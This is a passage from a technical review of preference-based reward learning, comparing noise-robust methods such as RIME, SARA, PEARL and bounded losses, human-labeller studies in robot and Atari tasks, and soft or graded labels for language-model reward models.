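Cheng and colleagues also recruited five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The researchers told them only the goal. Each student trained two agents, one with RIME and one with PEBBLE, using 100 labels for each. The program shuffled the two agents' clips so that the student couldn't tell which agent a clip came from. The labelling took about five minutes, or 20 with the waiting time.

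Nearly 40% of the students' labels were wrong according to a reward function that experts had written for the backflip. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE, although the published result is a chart of learning curves without exact scores.

If the students' errors had been constant flips, 100 labels at a rate of 40% would have been worth about four clean ones, which would hardly be enough to teach a backflip. Most of the errors were therefore probably on pairs where neither clip was much better. Some may not have been errors, since a student could reasonably rank two failed jumps differently from the written reward. So the trial is encouraging for RIME with inexperienced labellers, but it doesn't show that the method can cope with constant flips at a rate of 40%. Cheng and colleagues count RIME as a failure on the Cheetah task at that flip rate.

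### Errors that depend on the fragments

Li and colleagues tested RIME on structured errors. They started with a teacher that always prefers the higher true return, then reversed between 10 and 40% of its labels according to one of these rules:

- *Similarity*: errors are more likely when the two fragments are alike. One version measures the distance between the raw observations and actions. Another first compresses each fragment with a neural network, a variational autoencoder, and measures the distance between the compressed versions.
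- *Feature magnitude*: errors fall on pairs that differ greatly in some visible feature. In the walking and running tasks this is the torque at the robot's joints, because violent movements can make a fragment hard to judge.
- *Predicted margin*: errors fall on the pairs whose returns the reward model currently predicts to be closest. The affected pairs change as the model learns.
- *Hybrids*: a weighted score combines the predicted margin with similarity or feature magnitude, and the pairs with the highest scores get wrong labels.

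The table gives the final true returns with 30% of labels wrong, averaged over five runs.

| Which labels are wrong | Walker, RIME | Walker, PEBBLE | HalfCheetah, RIME | HalfCheetah, PEBBLE | Quadruped, RIME | Quadruped, PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant flips | 363 | 535 | 473 | 466 | 313 | 130 |
| Similarity (raw) | 517 | 361 | 381 | 399 | 214 | 136 |
| Similarity (compressed) | 663 | 196 | 369 | 490 | 230 | 185 |
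| Feature magnitude | 625 | 209 | 440 | 307 | 216 | 127 |
| Predicted margin | 498 | 280 | 182 | 322 | 195 | 146 |
| Raw similarity and margin | 369 | 391 | 295 | 514 | 156 | 154 |
| Compressed similarity and margin | 267 | 428 | 433 | 440 | 150 | 102 |
| Magnitude and margin | 338 | 216 | 403 | 356 | 130 | 149 |

On HalfCheetah, RIME's return was 473 with constant flips and 182 when the errors followed the predicted margin, a difference of more than four standard errors. At an error rate of 40%, the returns were 309 and 2, respectively.

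On Walker, structured errors usually did less harm than constant flips. RIME scored 663 when the errors followed compressed similarity and 625 when they followed torque, compared with 363 for constant flips. Errors that followed feature magnitude, measured on the arm tasks by the movement of the robot's hand, also did less harm there. With 40% of labels wrong on Button Press, RIME's return was 2,907 with these errors and 1,238 with constant flips. Li and colleagues also included an adversarial rule that uses the true reward to choose wrong labels RIME is least likely to detect. Across all eight kinds of structured error and all four error rates, RIME did worse than with constant flips in 30 of 32 conditions on HalfCheetah, 24 on Quadruped and 11 on Walker.

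### What the filter can detect

A wrong label has a high loss only if the model confidently predicts the right answer. Errors chosen by predicted margin fall on pairs where the model isn't confident. If the model predicts a reward difference of 0.2 between two fragments, a label that contradicts this prediction has a loss of 0.80. RIME's threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker, so its filter would keep the label.

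Wrong labels on close pairs can do harm because these pairs are close only in predicted return, and their true returns may differ widely. Early in training, the model may give nearly the same score to a fragment where the robot runs and one where it lies on its back. Li and colleagues' rule reverses the label on every such pair, so the labels on these pairs consistently mark the worse fragment as better.

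With 30% of labels wrong on Walker, switching from constant flips to torque errors reduced PEBBLE's return from 535 to 209 but raised RIME's from 363 to 625. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME's filter detects errors more easily when they share an obvious feature. That explanation fits the Walker results, but nobody checked which labels the filter removed.

Li and colleagues conclude that methods without a filter outperform RIME in most settings. They compared it with PEBBLE and two of PEBBLE's variants, RUNE and SURF. RUNE encourages exploration where the reward models disagree, and SURF adds labels supplied by the reward model. Judging by the final returns in their tables, at least one of the three beat RIME in 26 of 32 conditions on HalfCheetah, 16 on Walker and 9 on Quadruped, though their text gives higher shares. However, if all four methods were equally good, RIME would still fall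 behind at least one of the others in about 24 of 32 conditions by chance. Compared with PEBBLE alone, RIME scored higher in 13 conditions on HalfCheetah, 21 on Walker and 28 on Quadruped. So the filter made no clear difference on HalfCheetah but helped on Quadruped, even with structured errors.

The results also vary widely between runs. Many standard deviations exceed 100, so with five runs per condition, a difference of 100 is often weak evidence of a real effect. Li and colleagues searched over several weights for the magnitude hybrid for each task and rate. If they kept the most damaging weight each time, as seems likely, the hybrid's effect is exaggerated.

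The two studies also differ on one basic result. With 1,000 labels and 30% constant flips on Walker, Cheng and colleagues reported 741 for RIME, while Li and colleagues got 363 with RIME's own settings. The gap is nearly four standard errors, and nobody has explained it. On Quadruped the two results agree (301 and 313). The apparent advantage of structured errors on Walker may therefore be partly due to an unusually low score for constant flips.

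### A teacher that was wrong 46% of the time

Li and colleagues also used real labeling errors, made by a model from the Qwen2.5-VL family, which takes both images and text. They gave the model two images from the CartPole task and asked which was closer to the goal of keeping a pole upright on a cart. They did not train on pairs for which the model answered that it was unsure or that there was no difference.

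The smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, gave the wrong answer 45.8% of the time, not much better than guessing. The agent trained on its labels still reached a return of −201, where higher is better. With labels flipped at a constant rate of 45.8%, the return was −2,237.

Most of the model's errors were on pictures in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle. Suppose that nine pairs in ten are nearly identical and the teacher labels them at random, while it labels the tenth pair correctly 92% of the time. Its overall error rate is then 45.8%. Training on the random labels correctly leads the reward model to give similar angles similar rewards, and training on the clear pairs leads it to give upright poles higher rewards. If labels were instead flipped at a constant rate of 45.8%, the clear pairs would be mislabeled 45.8% of the time rather than 8%.

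Better teachers did not have the same advantage. The 32-billion-parameter version was wrong on 7% of pairs and led to a return of −158, while constant flips at that rate gave −22. The 72-billion-parameter version was wrong on 0.8% and led to −46, while constant flips at that rate gave −23. Li and colleagues had only one run with each larger model, so the comparison is weak. The few errors of a good teacher may be systematic, but an unlucky run could produce the same result.

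In a second task, a robot arm had to push a football into a goal. The models mislabelled between 30% and 46% of pairs, and no agent solved the task with either the models' labels or labels flipped at a constant rate. In one published example, the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view. Errors like this do the most damage because the two fragments differ greatly in true reward.

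### Methods that don't judge each label

Another approach is to make the reward depend less on any single comparison. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) puts all preferred fragments into one set and all rejected fragments into another, and discards the record of which fragment beat which. Its method, SARA, trains a neural network to turn a group of fragments into a list of numbers, so that two groups of preferred fragments get similar lists, while preferred and rejected groups get different ones. SARA reshuffles the groups in every round of training, so the network has to learn features that most preferred fragments share. The reward for new behaviour is its similarity to the whole preferred set.

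Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on existing human labels for 100 to 500 pairs per task, and flipped some of the labels at random. The agents learned from fixed recordings instead of collecting new experience. They compared SARA with Preference Transformer, which fits a Bradley–Terry reward model. The table shows the normalised return averaged over the six tasks in the main results.

| Labels flipped in addition to people's own errors | None | 10% | 20% | 40% |
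|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA | 78 | 78 | 78 | 71 |
| Preference Transformer | 77 | 77 | 67 | 61 |
| Preference Transformer, dropping labels with high loss | 75 | 74 | 71 | 64 |

SARA had almost no advantage until a fifth of the labels were flipped. Rajaram and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage across all conditions, but their test treats the results at four flip rates on the same task as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

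Returns are also a poor measure of the quality of the learned reward in these tasks. On one Walker dataset with 20% of labels flipped, SARA's rewards correlated at 0.81 with the true reward and Preference Transformer's at 0.11, yet both policies scored about 109. With 40% flipped, Preference Transformer's correlation was −0.14 and its policy still scored 94. Much of the dataset came from an expert, so a policy that stays close to it can do well even with a poor reward.

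A drawback of splitting up the pairs is that a poor fragment that beat a terrible one goes into the preferred set, while a good fragment that lost to an excellent one goes into the rejected set. SARA relies on such cases being a minority.

*PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Bradley–Terry model but predicts a mean and a variance for each reward instead of a single number. Training uses both the mean and random draws from the predicted distribution, and a penalty stops the variance from collapsing to zero. Averaging over the draws moves the predicted probabilities towards 50%, so the mean rewards have to be further apart to match the same labels. This may counteract some of the shrinkage in reward differences that flipped labels cause.

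The wrong labels in PEARL's main experiment came from transferring labels from one task to another, not from human error or flipping. Liu and colleagues matched similar trajectories across tasks, and about 75% of the resulting labels were correct. Over ten pairs of tasks, policies trained on these labels succeeded about 78% of the time with distributional rewards and 71% with ordinary ones, compared with 84% for policies trained on correct labels. Distributional rewards did better on all ten pairs, but often by only a few percentage points and with a large spread over five runs. Liu and colleagues also flipped 10 to 30% of correct labels on three tasks. They report a clear advantage for distributional rewards at the higher rates, but show these results only in a chart.

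TREND (Huang and colleagues, 2025) filters labels by training three reward models, each of which learns from labels that the others have identified as clean. A model's mistakes therefore don't directly determine which labels it is trained on next. Li and colleagues report that TREND withstood flip rates of up to 40% but needed demonstrations of the task. They could not test it on structured errors because its code was not public.

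### A loss that limits the influence of each label

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, replace the cross-entropy loss. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well a reward function's ranking of pairs agrees with a person's, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Ordinary training can't maximise it directly, because it changes in jumps. Muslimani and colleagues therefore use a smooth version:

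$$\text{loss} = 1 - y\,\tanh(\alpha d)$$

Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first fragment and −1 if they preferred the second, d is the predicted difference in returns, and α controls how sharply the loss changes around d = 0. The loss for any label lies between 0 and 2, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit. With α = ½, if a label contradicts a predicted difference of 3, the gradient of this loss with respect to d has magnitude 0.09, compared with 0.95 under cross-entropy. At a difference of 5, the gradient of this loss has magnitude 0.01.

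If labels are flipped at a constant rate below 50%, the flips don't change which reward function has the lowest expected loss. Muslimani and colleagues extend this to flip rates that vary from pair to pair, provided every rate is below 50% and α is extremely large. The result covers a labeller who guesses more often on similar fragments, but not Li and colleagues' margin errors or a labeller who consistently overlooks spilled drinks, because the affected pairs have flip rates above 50%.

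The guarantee also covers only the order of the fragments. For a single pair, the average loss keeps falling as the predicted difference grows, whether 51% or 99% of the labels favour the first fragment. The loss therefore discards the information about proportions in the sampled labels, and the problem of the risky and safe actions returns.

Muslimani and colleagues report that the new loss matched or beat cross-entropy in three simple control tasks. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, it produced driving styles that better reflected different preferences. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues provides an indirect test with flipped labels. They had used the absolute difference between the label and the predicted probability as a loss, with 30% of labels flipped, and the new loss is exactly twice that difference when α = ½. Their loss raised PEBBLE's success on Button Press from 22% to 71%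 and its return on Quadruped from 125 to 246. On Walker it had little effect (453 against 431).

### When a correct label looks wrong

A large loss means the label contradicts the model's prediction, and either may be wrong. Suppose in the first fragments of the robot with the tray of drinks, the faster robot happens to spill less. The reward model learns to reward speed alone. A careful labeller then prefers a slow robot that spills nothing to a fast one that spills two drinks, while the model predicts a reward 2 higher for the fast one. The correct label has a loss of 2.13, so a threshold of 0.97 excludes it.

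RIME is most likely to discard or reverse the labels that could have corrected the model. The labels that remain mostly support rewarding speed. Training on them can increase the predicted difference, and if that difference reaches 7, RIME reverses the correct label and trains on it as further evidence for speed.

RIME partly protects against this. Its threshold is lenient at first, and it rechecks every stored label at each update, so an excluded label can return if the model improves. TREND's three models may make different early mistakes, but they can make the same ones if they all learn from labels with the same bias. Losses with an upper limit have a milder form of this problem. A correct label that contradicts a predicted difference of 5 stays in the data, but its force of 0.01 hardly affects the reward.

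Using information from outside the model can avoid this circularity. In a further experiment on Walker, Li and colleagues assumed that the experimenter knew the errors depended on similarity, and they removed or gave less weight to the most similar pairs regardless of the model's predictions. When the number of wrong labels was also known, this consistently beat RIME alone. When it wasn't, they trained only on the least similar half of the pairs, which still helped at error rates of 30 and 40% even though it discarded many correct labels.

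## Studies with human labellers

In the experiments so far, programs labelled most of the comparisons using a known reward. Human labels usually worked about as well as these synthetic ones, or somewhat worse. Ordinary mistakes explain part of the gap. Some of the clearest effects, good and bad, came from people judging fragments by something other than the sum of the task's rewards.

### Human and synthetic labels on the same tasks

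Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, and scored the trained policies by the true reward. On the robot tasks, the 700 human labels were as effective as roughly 350 to 700 error-free synthetic labels. On most of the Atari games, human labels were as effective as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly less so, and often about as effective as 40% fewer synthetic labels.

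If label flips at a constant rate had caused all of the lost efficiency, the formula for nearly equal fragments would give a flip rate of about 11% where 5,500 human labels matched 3,300 synthetic ones, and about 15% where human labels were half as efficient. These estimates are rough, because Christiano and colleagues suggest other causes besides mistakes. Several contractors labelled the same Atari run and may have disagreed with each other. They also worked at an uneven pace, and a burst of labels covers only the situations the agent is reaching at the time, even if every label is accurate.

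Each human curve comes from a single run, while the synthetic curves average five runs for the robots and three for Atari. A small gap on any one task could therefore be due to chance. Contractors did most of the labelling, but a researcher labelled two robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. The researchers also labelled the behaviours that had no written reward, such as the backflip and driving a racing car level with other cars (about 1,300 labels for the driving). These results show what a well-informed labeller can teach, which may be more than a contractor could.

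The contractors had detailed instructions. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. Before labelling an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. The experiments therefore measure how well people apply a goal they have been given, and are weaker evidence of how people would label a task if they had to decide for themselves what counts as good.

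Human labels worked better than synthetic ones in two tasks. On Ant, a four-legged robot, labellers were instructed to put standing upright ahead of speed. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful to the agent. In the racing game Enduro, the agent rarely managed to overtake a car by random exploration, so error-free labels based on the score gave it little to learn from. Human labellers tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to improve before it could score. Judged by the game's score, many of those labels would be wrong, or would at least show a preference where there should have been a tie.

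The agent trained with human labels never learned to finish the first level of Q\*bert, a game in which the player changes the colour of tiles by hopping on them. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge.

### When people try to guide the agent

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison on nine games with a different learning algorithm. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert player and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. The human labellers were again contractors, who judged 1.7-second clips.

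Human labels did better than synthetic ones only on BeamRider. They gave similar results on most games and clearly worse ones on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Their earlier advantage on Enduro disappeared. The new algorithm could learn Enduro from synthetic labels without demonstrations, and scored about 1,600, whereas Christiano and colleagues' agent had scored zero. So the labellers' encouragement on Enduro seems to have made up for the earlier algorithm's weak exploration.

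Ibarz and colleagues list four possible reasons for a low score: the reward model fits its labels badly, the agent fails to maximise the learned reward, the labeller makes mistakes, or the labeller wants something different from what the game rewards. Only the last two are specific to human labels. To separate them, the researchers added random mistakes to synthetic labels. They put their human labellers' mistake rate at 5% to 10% but don't explain how they measured it. Synthetic mistakes at those rates made little difference in most games but badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore can't explain much of the poor result on Pong and Breakout.

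In both games, the labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The learned reward also favoured hits, so the agent sometimes did better by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a maze full of traps, the labeller marked down clips in which the character died. The game's score has no penalty for dying, and the learned reward produced a passive agent. The labeller also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. This created places with a high predicted reward where the agent got stuck repeating itself instead of exploring.

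Rewarding progress towards overtaking helped in Enduro, but rewarding contact with the ball hurt in Pong. In both games, the labeller chose clips that looked like steps towards the goal. Rewarding such steps works when the agent can't collect the intermediate reward indefinitely without reaching the goal, but a labeller who sees two short clips is unlikely to notice when it can.

Human labellers also missed small differences. On Q\*bert, the reward model trained on human labels, unlike the one trained on synthetic labels, could not distinguish clips in which the agent changed one tile from clips in which it changed two. Over 1,000 steps, however, both models' predicted totals agreed well with the score. Errors like these resemble the effect of a tie threshold, and the experiments with simulated teachers suggest that they are fairly harmless.

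The synthetic labels had advantages in these comparisons. For the analysis of the reward models, Ibarz and colleagues picked the most successful synthetic run but had only one human run. That synthetic run also had extra labels, generated automatically by preferring the expert's clips to the agent's. People labelled new clips only about every six hours, after 12 rounds of training, while the program labelled them after every round. Slower correction could have made the loopholes in Pong and Breakout last longer.

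### Judging the decision instead of the result

The labellers in these experiments may have been following a rule that summed reward doesn't capture. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a fragment by its *regret*, or shortfall from the best available behaviour. Let V\*(s) be the return that an agent would collect from situation s onwards if it acted perfectly. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a fragment is

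$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

The term in brackets is the reward collected so far plus the most that the agent can still collect. A fragment of perfect play has zero regret, and every mistake increases the regret. The probability of preferring the first fragment is the logistic function of the second fragment's regret minus the first's. When luck is involved, the formula compares each action with the one that was best before the outcome was known, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

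To test the idea, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a delivery van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move subtracts 1 point on plain road and 2 on brick. Coins add 1, roadblocks subtract 1, reaching the destination adds 50, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50 and ends the episode.

Suppose the best route from the van's current position crosses three brick cells and earns 37 in total. In fragment A, the van drives three cells away from the destination on plain road and must return the same way. In fragment B, the van crosses the three brick cells.

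| Fragment | Reward so far | Best possible final total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain road, wrong direction | −3 | 31 | 6 |
| B: brick, best route | −6 | 37 | 0 |

At a temperature of 3, a person who compares summed reward would choose A 73% of the time, while one who compares regret would choose B 88% of the time.

Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They taught the participants the rules and the rewards, expressed in dollars, and asked each for 40 to 50 comparisons. They removed the answers of people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred a crash into a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because everyone had learned the same rewards, the researchers could calculate the summed reward and the regret of every fragment.

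The regret model predicted the labellers' answers better than the summed-reward model did. Between fragments with equal summed reward, people tended to prefer the one that left the van in a better position. Policies also tended to be better when the learning algorithm assumed regret. Assuming summed reward produced moderately good policies only when the training data included a second batch of pairs, collected solely to improve that model's results. Without those pairs, the policies were worse than random driving.

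The result comes from one small game with predictable moves, where a person can often see whether the van is heading the right way. Knox and colleagues designed the map so that bad behaviour is easy to spot but the best route is often hard to find, which makes the test less favourable to their model. Labellers may not be able to judge regret at all in a task they understand less well. The instructions in the Atari experiments discouraged people from judging regret by asking them to judge only the events in the clip.

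### How a different rule looks like noise

If a researcher who knows the true reward checks the labels against summed reward, a labeller who follows regret gets 88% of the answers "wrong" on the pair of A and B. These answers count as structured errors under that check, even though the labeller hasn't made a mistake.

What the reward model learns from such labels depends on what it can observe. A simple model might have one weight for plain road and one for brick. Elsewhere on the map, the van can take either three plain cells along the best route or a detour over three brick cells that leaves it no better placed than before. The regrets are 0 and 6, so here the labeller chooses plain road 88% of the time. If both kinds of pair are equally common, the model's best fit gives plain road and brick the same weight and predicts 50% for every pair. The labeller then appears to choose at random,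 even though each preference is strong and consistent. If one kind of pair were less common, a filter like RIME's could discard the labels for that kind.

A more flexible model that also observes the van's position and direction can fit these answers exactly. The regret of a fragment is a sum over steps, so the model can learn a reward of −2 for each step in the wrong direction in A and 0 for each step along the best route. In episodes of fixed length, an agent that maximises these rewards will follow the best route, but they are valid only for this map. If someone moved the destination, the true rewards for plain road and brick would still apply, but an agent using the learned rewards would drive the van to the old address.

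### Changing how people answer

Researchers can change the learning algorithm to match how people compare fragments, or ask people to compare them the way the algorithm assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports experiments on the second approach, using the delivery game. One group saw each fragment's summed reward or regret on the screen. Another had lessons in calculating one of the two, with practice pairs and feedback. A third had no lessons but answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage choices based on summed reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage choices based on regret. The control groups for the lessons and the reworded questions answered "Which path do you prefer?".

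In the table, a learned reward counts as better if it led to a near-optimal policy more often than a reward learned from the control group's labels. The researchers judged this from curves, without a statistical test. In every row, the learning algorithm assumed that people's labels followed the rule they were supposed to follow.

| Change | Intended rule | People (changed / control) | Did answers move towards the rule? | Was the learned reward better? |
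|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers on the screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Lessons | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | No |
| Lessons | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Lessons, then a different game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Lessons, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Reworded question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
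| Reworded question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The lessons and the rewording are practical in real use, but showing the numbers isn't, because it requires the true reward. Rewording takes almost no effort, but its effect was small. Another question was meant to encourage a third rule, which counts lucky outcomes in the fragment's favour. In a version of the game with random teleporters, that question moved people towards regret instead.

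People leaned towards regret even without training. In the different game, the control group's answers fitted regret better than the answers of people trained on summed reward fitted summed reward. The trained groups' opinions were consistent with this. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people taught to prefer the higher final score still possible rated their agreement with that rule at 6.3 on average, while those taught to prefer the higher score so far rated their agreement with their rule at 4.2.

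After the lessons in summed reward, people's answers followed the assumed rule more closely, but the learned reward was worse. The researchers attribute this to the fact that summed-reward comparisons provide limited information about a reward, and even less when the labels contain no randomness.

The evidence for the lessons and the rewording is weaker than the significance tests suggest. Each group had nine or ten people, who gave up to 50 answers each, and the tests compare the groups pair by pair, as though every answer came from a different person. One unusual participant could account for a tenth of a group's data. The lessons in regret also improved the learned reward in the different game without measurably changing the answers there, which suggests that chance affects the learned rewards a good deal.

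### How often people get it wrong

Human error rates measured on fragments vary widely. Ibarz and colleagues reported a rate of 5% to 10%, while in RIME's backflip trial almost 40% of the students' labels disagreed with an expert's reward function. The two groups of labellers may not differ in quality, because the share of slips, near-ties and differences of opinion depends on which pairs people see.

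Some people also give answers that are close to useless. The researchers removed the data of 19 of 49 participants in the experiments with lessons, and of 33 of 60 in the experiments with a reworded question. These participants had scored below 3.5 out of 6 on questions about the game or had chosen a fragment with the worst possible ending over one without it. A project that recruits online labellers without such a check might keep all of their answers. Such participants' errors would probably be more like flips than choice randomness, because someone who hasn't understood the game can get even easy pairs wrong.

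Training made people more decisive. The untrained group answered "can't tell" on 27 of 500 pairs, compared with 9 for the group trained on regret and 3 for the group trained on summed reward. This shows that a clear rule is easier to apply, but not that the same person would give the same answer twice.

Researchers would have to repeat some pairs to measure consistency directly. Showing a pair to the same person again after a delay would reveal how random that person's choices are, and showing it to several people would reveal how much they disagree. In the experiments with lessons and reworded questions, no two people in the same group labelled the same pair, except in a final attention check. This covers more of the game for the same money, but researchers can't use the data to separate a person's randomness from disagreement between people.

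Showing the same pair more than once would also help to separate randomness in choices from flipped labels and structured errors. A single error rate doesn't separate them, so it is a poor guide to setting a noise correction.

### Answers on a scale from 0 to 1

Ibarz and colleagues point out that a pair of fragments with rewards of 10 and 11 gets the same label as a pair with rewards of 10 and 100. One remedy is to ask people how much better the chosen fragment is.

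Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose letting the labeller enter any value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for no difference. A person could answer 0.87, for example, to express a fairly strong preference. The number goes straight into the usual cross-entropy loss as a soft label. (Their paper gives the direction of the scale both ways, with 1 meaning a preference for the first fragment in one place and for the second in another.)

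One paper compared graded labels with the usual three answers on five simulated robot tasks, using 700 or 1,400 labels. With 1,400 labels, grading raised the return on Walker by about 1,000 and on Swimmer from about 300 to 350, but made no difference on Hopper. The paper refers to human input throughout but reports no participants. It describes a program that calculates the grades from the true reward, so this was probably another experiment with a simulated teacher.

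The program bases its grade on the better fragment's reward, not on the difference between the two rewards. It places the better fragment's reward on a scale from 0 at the 10th percentile of all the fragments' rewards to 1 at the 90th, and sets the grade to 0.5 plus half of that value. If the percentiles are 0 and 40, the grade is 0.975 when the first fragment earns 38 and the second 37, and 0.625 when they earn 10 and 0. Under the cross-entropy loss, these grades correspond to reward differences of 3.7 and 0.5, although the true differences are 1 and 10.

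The higher returns may still be real, because such grades contain information that comparisons lack. A grade near 1 indicates that the better fragment is among the best so far, and a grade near 0.5 indicates that both fragments are poor. But the experiment doesn't test soft labels in the sense of preference probabilities and can't show whether people would give useful grades. Cao and colleagues also tried to save labelling time by predicting some of the grades with a regression model. Replacing 30% of the labels this way did little harm on most tasks, but replacing half of them removed the advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning.

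A person who answers 0.8 could mean a probability, a strength of preference or a degree of confidence. The cross-entropy loss treats the answer as a probability, as if the person would choose the first fragment in 80% of repeated comparisons. Someone who sees one robot finish a few centimetres ahead of another would choose the leading robot nearly every time, so the probability is close to 1. The same person might enter 0.55, because that robot is only slightly better. Training on 0.55 gives a difference in returns of 0.2, whereas training on repeated choices would give a much larger one. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for someone who judges small differences so reliably.

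A labeller's confidence can also affect the label. A person may enter 0.5 on a slider because the clip is confusing and they can't tell which fragment is better. Christiano and colleagues distinguished this case from a tie by using separate "tie" and "can't tell" buttons. A slider records both as 0.5, so the reward model would learn that the fragments are equally good even when the labeller couldn't judge them.

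Even if everyone used the slider to express strength of preference, the numbers would need converting to probabilities. Suppose a person treats the scale as linear and grades A over B at 0.7 and B over C at 0.7. They would then grade A over C at 0.9, which is twice as far from the midpoint of 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two preferences of 0.7 imply one of about 0.84, so no single set of rewards fits all three answers. If the person also graded C over a fourth fragment, D, at 0.7, a linear scale would put A over D at 1.1, above the maximum of 1. People also differ in how readily they use the ends of the scale.

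Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found it much easier for people to compare fragments consistently than to score them consistently. Those scores were for single fragments, but people could have the same difficulty when grading pairs with a slider. Researchers could check by asking for grades and then repeating some of the pairs as plain choices. If people choose the first fragment about 80% of the time on the pairs they graded 0.8, the grades can serve as soft labels. If they choose it 95% of the time, the researchers could replace 0.8 with 0.95 before training, as long as the relationship between grades and choices is similar for different people and different kinds of fragment.

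## Language-model experiments with soft and graded labels

Soft labels are more common in language-model research than in control tasks. In a direct comparison, reward models trained on exact preference probabilities were more accurate than those trained on sampled labels. Whether soft labels also produce better policies depends on the training method. Many of the numbers that researchers use as soft labels aren't preference probabilities.

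### From fragments to responses

A person comparing language-model outputs sees a prompt and two complete responses. The reward model reads the prompt and one response, and outputs a score. Researchers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a number.

The score replaces the summed reward, so the reward model no longer has to identify which step made a fragment better. This also removes the need to choose a fragment length or discount factor. The policy still has to learn which words led to the score. The loss and the labels stay the same, and a score difference of 1 still corresponds to a preference probability of 0.73.

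Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the labels don't determine any constant added to every score for that prompt. This is harmless because a policy only chooses between responses to the same prompt.

### Where soft labels come from

The usual loss treats every soft label as a preference probability, but only some sources of soft labels estimate one.

| Origin | How researchers get the number | Does it estimate a preference probability? |
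|---|---|---|
| Votes | Share of raters who prefer the first response | Yes, with sampling error |
| Strength ratings | A fixed number for each answer, such as 0.75 for "slightly better" | Only if people choose that response about 75% of the time |
| An AI judge | The probability the judge gives to naming the first response | Only if the judge's confidence matches people's choices |
| Another reward model | The logistic function of its predicted margin | Only if its margins have the right scale |
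| Label smoothing | The same number, such as 0.95, for every preferred response | No |

Votes are the most direct source of soft labels, but they are expensive to collect. Even with ten raters, if the true probability is 0.73, the share of votes has a standard error of 0.14, so a label of 0.6 or 0.9 would not be unusual.

Rating the strength of a preference takes little extra effort, because the rater is already comparing the responses. A typical scale runs from "negligibly better" through "slightly better" and "better" to "significantly better". Meta collected ratings like these for its language model Llama 3. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, it then treated the top two levels as the same and discarded the pairs with lower ratings.

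Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common ways to keep the ratings:

- *Soft labels* assign each level a probability, for example 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 from the strongest to the weakest. The best-fitting score differences are then 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.
- *Margins* subtract a number from the predicted difference before calculating the loss, for example 3, 2, 1 or 0. A "significantly better" pair with a predicted difference of 3 then gets the same push as an unadjusted pair with a predicted difference of 0. The loss still has no finite minimum if every label favours the same response.
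- *Scaling* multiplies the loss by a number such as 3, 2 or 1, so that strong preferences count for more.

Scaling by strength of preference can change which response the reward model scores higher. Suppose seven raters find the first response slightly better, with a weight of 1, and three find the second significantly better, with a weight of 3. The second response then has 9 of the 16 units of weight, so the reward model learns to score it higher even though most raters prefer the first. A developer may want this, but the weighted share no longer estimates how often people prefer each response.

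In all three methods, someone picks the numbers by hand. Nothing in the data shows that "slightly better" should mean 0.75 rather than 0.65, although 0.75 implies a score difference nearly twice as large.

### Finer answers with the same average

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* assumes that the graded labels for each pair of responses average to the share of the population that prefers the first response. Individual raters can be wrong, as long as their errors cancel out. The assumption takes its name, "wisdom of the crowd", from a 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The average of 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198.

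If 73% of people prefer the first response, yes-or-no labels satisfy the assumption when 73% are ones and 27% are zeros. Labels with a tie option, where a tie counts as 0.5, can satisfy it with 46% ones and 54% ties, because 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73. Since the loss is linear in the label, both kinds of label lead to the same reward model with unlimited data.

The labels with ties and the yes-or-no labels differ when data are limited. Replacing each 0.5 in the labels with ties with a coin flip produces exactly the yes-or-no labels, 73% ones and 27% zeros. The coin flips add variance and no information about the responses, so keeping the 0.5s can only help.

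The paper proves a general version of this argument using *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a family of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter bound on the difference between a model's loss on its training data and on new data. Under the assumption, the complexity with any graded scale is no higher than with yes-or-no labels and no lower than with exact probabilities. The result concerns a bound, so it doesn't establish how much a finer scale will improve accuracy.
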